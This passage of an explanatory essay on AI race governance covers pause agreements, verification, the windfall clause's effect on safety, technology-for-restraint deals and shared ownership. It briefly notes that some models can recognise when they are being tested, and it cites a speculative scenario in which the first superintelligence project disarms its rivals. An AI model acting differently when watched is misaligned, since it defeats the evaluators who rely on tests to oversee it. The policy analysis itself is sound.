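### Rivals outside the agreement

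American developers could all keep to an agreement and still lose their lead to a Chinese developer. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this objection some support. In one example, the leader earns 0.3448 by racing and 0.3396 if it slows down while its rival never does. That loss of about 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race.

Developers with a lead have some room to slow down. If American developers were five months ahead, they could stop for three and still be in front, even if nobody else slowed. They could do this only once unless they rebuilt the lead. Nobody knows how long the lead is, because the best systems may be private. Export controls on chips might lengthen it, but Beijing could reasonably see a pause combined with tighter controls as an attempt to stay ahead.

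For longer pauses, Washington and Beijing would need an agreement of their own. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the two countries. If so, a shared belief that the danger is high would do much to slow both down. But their model assumes that both sides face the same risk and know how large it is. In the example with profits of 20 and 10 percent, a government that put the risk at 3 percent a year would race whatever its rival did, while one that put it at 12 percent would want to wait. Talks that brought the two estimates closer could therefore help even without a treaty, and the governments could hold them in the new dialogue.

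### Checking that rivals keep their word

A developer that breaks a shared rule gains more than one that speeds up in an open race, because its rivals are holding back. In Gan's model, three developers each have a one-in-three chance of the prize if they all finish at the same time. A secret head start would raise a developer's chance to 38.5 percent if it were three months long and to 55 percent if it were a year long.

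Gan's rule would be hard to check. An inspector can count the chips in a data centre, but the same chips can be used to serve customers, study safety or train a stronger model. AI agents that do research make this harder, because their work can look like ordinary customer use from outside. Inspectors with enough access to tell the difference would also see trade secrets, which a government may not want to show to a foreign government.

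An agreement could use a trigger that is easier to observe than how every chip is used. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett propose that developers pause together when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. But developers would have to submit their unreleased models for testing, and some models can now recognise when someone is testing them.

Better monitoring can weaken cooperation. In *Racing to Ruin*, a firm that will quickly learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to keep going until it knows, and if both firms do this, neither stops. At middling levels of trust, somewhat faster detection destroys the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once, and only much faster detection makes it worthwhile for one to stop before the other. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a stop is permanent. A firm that could restart would risk less by stopping first, so a short pause with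 a fixed end date may be the easiest kind to begin. Evaluators would have to check only that everyone had stopped for a few weeks, and a developer that caught its rival cheating would have lost only those weeks.

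## Would sharing the gains make a race safer?

Agreements to slow down are fragile because every developer that signs one still wants to win. Sharing the gains would weaken that motive, since a firm has less reason to neglect safety when second place is worth nearly as much as first.

But few winners would hand a large part of the prize to a rival. Under the best-known proposal, the winner would give money to the public instead, so the effect on a race depends on how much the losing firms care about where the money goes.

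### The windfall clause

A windfall clause is a firm's promise to give away part of any extremely large profits, made before anyone knows whether it will earn them. In *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020) suggest treating profits as a windfall once they reach about 1 percent of everything the world produces in a year, which today would be more than $1 trillion. They found no firm that had ever earned that much. Apple's profits in 2018 were about 0.06 percent of world output.

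The amount a firm gives away rises in bands, like an income tax.

| Yearly profit as a share of world output | Share of the profit in this band that the firm gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a firm makes $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives nothing from the first $268 billion, about $24 billion from the next $2.4 trillion, and $464 billion from the rest. In total, it gives $488 billion, a little under 10 percent of its profit.

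O'Keefe and colleagues offer these rates only as an illustration, but they explain the design. Bands tied to world output would still make sense if AI made the whole economy much larger. The small payments below 1 percent would test the system early and make it harder for a firm to claim later that it never meant to be bound. A firm that earns more always keeps more, because each rate applies only to the profit in its band.

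The promise would be a binding contract between the firm and a "distributor", an organisation that would spend the money for the public good, for example on people who had lost their jobs to AI. Directors of American companies must act in the company's interest, but courts usually defer to their judgement about donations and consider what they could have known at the time. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in a shorter paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, compare the promise to share options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million, and he later made more than $5.3 billion from them. The grant was reasonable because nobody could have counted on such a rise.

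O'Keefe and colleagues estimate that the promise has an expected present cost of $649 million, in 2010 dollars, for a firm with a 1 percent chance of reaching the $5 trillion. If the chance were 20 percent, the cost would be about $13 billion. Investors who value Anthropic at $1.5 trillion must think very large profits are reasonably likely. The legal argument for signing has therefore probably become weaker, because directors who signed now would be giving up more and would need better reasons. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest several, including public goodwill, easier hiring and a lower risk that governments will seize the company or tax it heavily.

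### What a pledge does to a race

These reasons have little to do with safety, but *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* gives one that does. It takes the race model of Armstrong and colleagues and adds a pledge to share the gains. In that model, the leader's safety is its chance of avoiding disaster, and it equals the leader's lead divided by the firms' enmity, e, which measures how much a firm minds losing to a rival.

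The winner now gives away a fraction τ of the prize. The number e_w measures how little firms value the donation. If e_w is 0, firms value donated money as much as money they keep, and if e_w is 1, they consider donating it as bad as a disaster. With e_w at 0.2, a firm values a donated dollar at 80 cents.

A winner that avoids disaster keeps 1 − τ and values its donation at τ(1 − e_w), which adds up to 1 − τe_w. The loser likes the donation just as much, but values what the winner keeps at only (1 − τ)(1 − e). The difference between winning and losing is therefore e(1 − τ), where it used to be e. Dividing it by the value of winning gives the enmity that now governs the race:

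Effective enmity = e(1 − τ) ÷ (1 − τe_w)

The earlier example had a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, so the leader's safety was 0.25. If both firms pledge half and e_w is 0.2, effective enmity is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, and safety rises to 0.45. If they pledge 80 percent, effective enmity is 0.16 ÷ 0.84, or 0.19. That is less than the lead, so the leader can be completely safe.

| | No pledge | Half | 80 percent |
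|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's safety | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1 |
| Leader's payoff | 0.25 | 0.405 | 0.84 |
| Follower's payoff | 0.05 | 0.225 | 0.68 |

Both firms gain from the larger pledge. The leader trades a one-in-four chance of the whole prize for a guaranteed 0.84, which is the 0.2 it keeps plus a donation it values at 0.64. The follower gets 0.68 by losing. It could still win by lowering its safety to just under 0.8, but that would be worth only about 0.67, so it has no reason to try.

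The rates that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest would improve safety much less. A firm that earned 2 percent of world output would give away about 10 percent of its profits, and a pledge of that size would raise safety only from 0.25 to 0.27 in this example. Their clause could fund a great deal of public spending without making the race noticeably safer.

### Which firms would sign

The leader's willingness to pledge depends on how much it values the donation. In this example, some pledge leaves it better off as long as e_w is below 0.8. A company that answers to investors might value a donated dollar at 10 cents, which makes e_w 0.9. It would have to pledge about 97 percent to be completely safe, and its payoff would be 0.13, about half of what it gets with no pledge. It would refuse, even though the follower would gain from the pledge.

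Firms might also sign before anyone knows who will lead. Only a pledge of the whole prize guarantees safety then, because the lead could turn out to be tiny. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* finds that even this pledge is worthwhile for two firms in a moderately dangerous race if e_w is no higher than about 0.4. Firms become more willing to sign as the race becomes more dangerous, because they gain more from making it safe. A leader that is already far enough ahead to be completely safe gains nothing by signing.

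The paper assumes that the clause takes effect only once every competitor has signed, but it could still help if only the leader signed. If the leader pledged 80 percent, its safety would rise to about 0.63, because the follower would still value the donation if it lost the race. Safety would barely change if only the follower signed.

Sharing the gains makes a race safer only if the follower cares about the people who get the money. A Chinese developer may not mind whether OpenAI's profits go to shareholders or to American citizens. If it values both equally little, the leader's safety stays at 0.25 however much the leader gives away. A fund like the one in the Sanders bill might therefore make a race among American firms safer, but it would probably do little in a race with China. A clause that paid people everywhere would be more likely to help there.

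### Whether the winner would pay

Neither firm wants to scrap the pledge during the race. Even after learning that it is ahead, the leader expects a payoff of 0.84 with the 80 percent pledge and 0.25 without it. It might ask to reduce the pledge slightly, since 79 percent would be enough.

Once a firm has won the race without a disaster, it is tempted to break its pledge, because it gets 0.84 if it pays and 1 if it keeps everything. If its rivals expect it to break the pledge, the pledge does much less for safety. For example, if they think there is only an even chance that anyone could make the winner pay, an 80 percent pledge has the same effect as a certain pledge of 40 percent, and safety is 0.38 instead of 1.

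OpenAI has already changed a similar arrangement. In 2019 it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its nonprofit parent. In 2025 it removed the limit in a restructuring that left the nonprofit with about a quarter of the company. A contract with an independent distributor would be harder to change, because the distributor could go to court.

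Courts may not be able to enforce a windfall clause if the winner becomes extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a speculative case in which the first project to build superintelligence could quickly disarm every other military power and stop anyone else from building a similar system. The project might then choose to give some power back, but nobody could force it to. A windfall clause is easiest to enforce when the winner is rich but still has to obey a government, which is also when competitors have the least to fear from losing the race.

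### Trading technology for restraint

States have no court that could enforce such a contract, so a deal between them has to give each side a continuing reason to keep it. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper, studies a deal in which the follower gives up one technology and receives others. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries use nuclear energy and checks that they are not building bombs.

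In the model, two states do research. Each discovery brings some ordinary benefit and has a small chance of being the breakthrough that ends the race. Research can also cause accidents that harm both states. Under the deal, the follower stops its research, and whenever the leader discovers something new, it gives the follower one older discovery that it has already tested, so the gap between them stays the same.

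If the leader shares its technology and the follower stops its own research, the leader can be sure of reaching the breakthrough first. The follower gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research. Both have fewer accidents to fear, because only one state is trying out new technology. If either breaks the deal, they go back to racing.

Whether the leader and the follower agree to share depends on the gap between them. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, the deal works only if the follower is two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it would rather race, because it has a good chance of overtaking the leader. If it is three or more behind, the leader would rather race, because it will probably win anyway. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". It appears when ordinary AI is fairly valuable and the breakthrough matters a lot. If ordinary AI is worth little,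 a follower that is far enough behind gives up without a deal, and if it is worth too much, the two sides won't agree to a deal at any gap.

Higher stakes can make the deal easier to reach. When Stafford and Trager reduced the harm from losing in the same example, the follower became willing to stop at any gap, but the leader no longer found it worthwhile to share anything.

Sharing technology often works better than paying money. Suppose the leader pays the follower $10 billion a year to do no research. The gap grows every year, and after perhaps five years the follower can no longer catch up, so the leader stops paying. A follower that foresees this refuses at the start. If the leader pays $50 billion in advance, the follower can take the money and race anyway. Shared technology keeps the follower close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep the deal. In some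 cases in the model, however, only money works.

The deal can sometimes hold without good monitoring, because cheating isn't always worthwhile. A follower that researches in secret has to pay for the work, and an accident could expose it.

### How well the nuclear example fits

Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as their historical case. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a ban on spreading nuclear weapons. Countries without the weapons objected that they would get nothing in return, and some of them could have built a bomb within about a decade. The final treaty promised them help with civilian nuclear technology.

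Only nine countries have nuclear weapons today, although about 40 could build them. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the trade, because some countries also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them. Stafford and Trager cite several studies which found that countries that received civilian help were more likely to seek weapons, though one also found that joining the treaty made a weapons programme less likely.

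The same trade would be harder with AI. Inspectors can measure whether uranium is pure enough for a bomb, but a model that writes good software may also be good at hacking and helping build its successor. The leader could reduce this risk by sharing only specialised tools, such as models that design medicines, or by giving access it could later withdraw.

The leader may also have too little to offer. Open-weight models already trail the best public ones by only months, so a promise of slightly older technology is worth little to China. The leader would have to offer something followers can't easily get, such as the advanced chips it now restricts or models like Claude Mythos that it keeps from most customers. These are also the things it has most reason to hold back. A rival only a few months behind may also be too close to the lead to give up racing. We can't tell from the race model, because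 nobody knows how many of its "discoveries" correspond to a month of real research.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A leader can share benefits without changing who is stronger. Money, medicines and access to a model over the internet make the recipient better off, but the leader can stop supplying them. Sharing power means giving the recipient something it can use even if the leader objects, such as a model's weights or a veto over how the leader uses its best system. The distinction isn't sharp, since a large enough sum of money also gives the recipient power.

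A country with no frontier developer might accept benefits without any power. But China would be giving up its own project, and if the United States later cut off the benefits, China would have no quick way to replace them, so it would probably insist on some power too. Any power it gained would reduce the lead that the deal was meant to protect, which would give the American government reason to refuse.

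Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, proposes letting people and governments worldwide buy shares in the companies that build AGI. Rivals of the United States could buy them too, with any one country perhaps limited to 20 percent. Some shares would carry extra votes, and a company could reserve these for citizens of countries that accept common rules on responsible AI. The American government would still regulate the companies, but it would promise not to nationalise them or force foreigners to sell. Companies could also put data centres in several countries, and those countries could seize the data centres as a last resort if the United States broke its promise.

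A stake in the leading company would somewhat weaken a rival's incentive to race. Suppose AGI is worth $1 trillion to whoever builds it, and China could spend $250 billion on a project with a 30 percent chance of beating an American company. With no stake, China would gain $50 billion on average by racing, so it races. If it owns 20 percent of the American company, it gets $200 billion by staying out. Racing would bring it an average of $300 billion from its own project and $140 billion from its shares, which pay out only if the American company wins. After subtracting the project's cost, that leaves $190 billion, so China does slightly better by staying out. But if the project cost $200 billion, China would still race.

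Bostrom writes that foreign shareholding would not make America's rivals abandon their own projects today, but might make those projects less urgent or smaller "at the margins". He also says that he doesn't hold the proposal with great conviction and set it out so that others could compare it with the alternatives.

The shares would also cost money. At Anthropic's valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 20 percent stake would cost $300 billion, and a buyer who paid a fair price would gain only if the company did better than investors expected. A stake is therefore more like insurance against an American victory than a gift, and poor countries could afford little of it. Bostrom accepts that this is unfair, but points out that an American government project would exclude the 95.8 percent of people who live outside the United States. American law could also prevent such purchases, because a government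 committee can block foreign investors from buying large stakes in companies that matter to national security.

In one version of the proposal, a single company buys its competitors with the government's approval. This could end the race inside the United States, but it would also end the competition that keeps prices low. Bostrom takes no position on whether one company would be better than several. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* tentatively prefers a project that several countries run together. Such a project would be more likely to have a monopoly, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety, but it might also concentrate power and make worse decisions.

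### Prestige and security

All these proposals work best when people are racing for something they can divide, such as profit, rather than something only one of them can have, such as being the first to build AGI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* assumes that the whole prize is divisible. If 40 percent of what a developer wants is instead fame or control that it can't give away, then even donating all the money would raise safety in the earlier example only to 0.55.

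The problem is worse for states that fear each other. If a government thinks a rival's AI could disarm its missiles, owning 20 percent of the company that built the AI won't make it feel safe. Bostrom accepts that such a government might continue its own project even if it trusted the United States to pay shareholders. It might care more about help with its defences, or about a treaty limiting military uses of AI, though it would have to trust the leader to keep to the treaty after winning the race.

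### More competitors for a larger prize

A safer race is worth more to everyone in it. In the example with an 80 percent pledge, the two firms' combined payoff rises from 0.30 to 1.52. The higher payoff could attract new competitors, which would shrink the lead. If the lead fell from 0.2 to 0.1, the same pledge would produce a safety level of only about 0.53.

Whether new competitors enter depends on who gets the money. A windfall clause pays the public, so a firm benefits from it even if it stays out of the race. If an outsider values the result as the follower does, then with the pledge, winning is worth 0.16 more than staying out, compared with 0.20 more without it. The pledge therefore gives newcomers slightly less reason to enter, even though the total has grown.

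Paying countries to leave an AI race can encourage others to enter it. If the United States paid every country that closed a frontier project, a country without one might start one to get the money. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty reduced this problem by promising all its members help with civilian nuclear technology, including those that had never worked on a bomb. An AI agreement could also reward every country that stayed out of the race. This would cost the leader more, and a country with a real chance of winning would still demand better terms than one with no chance.
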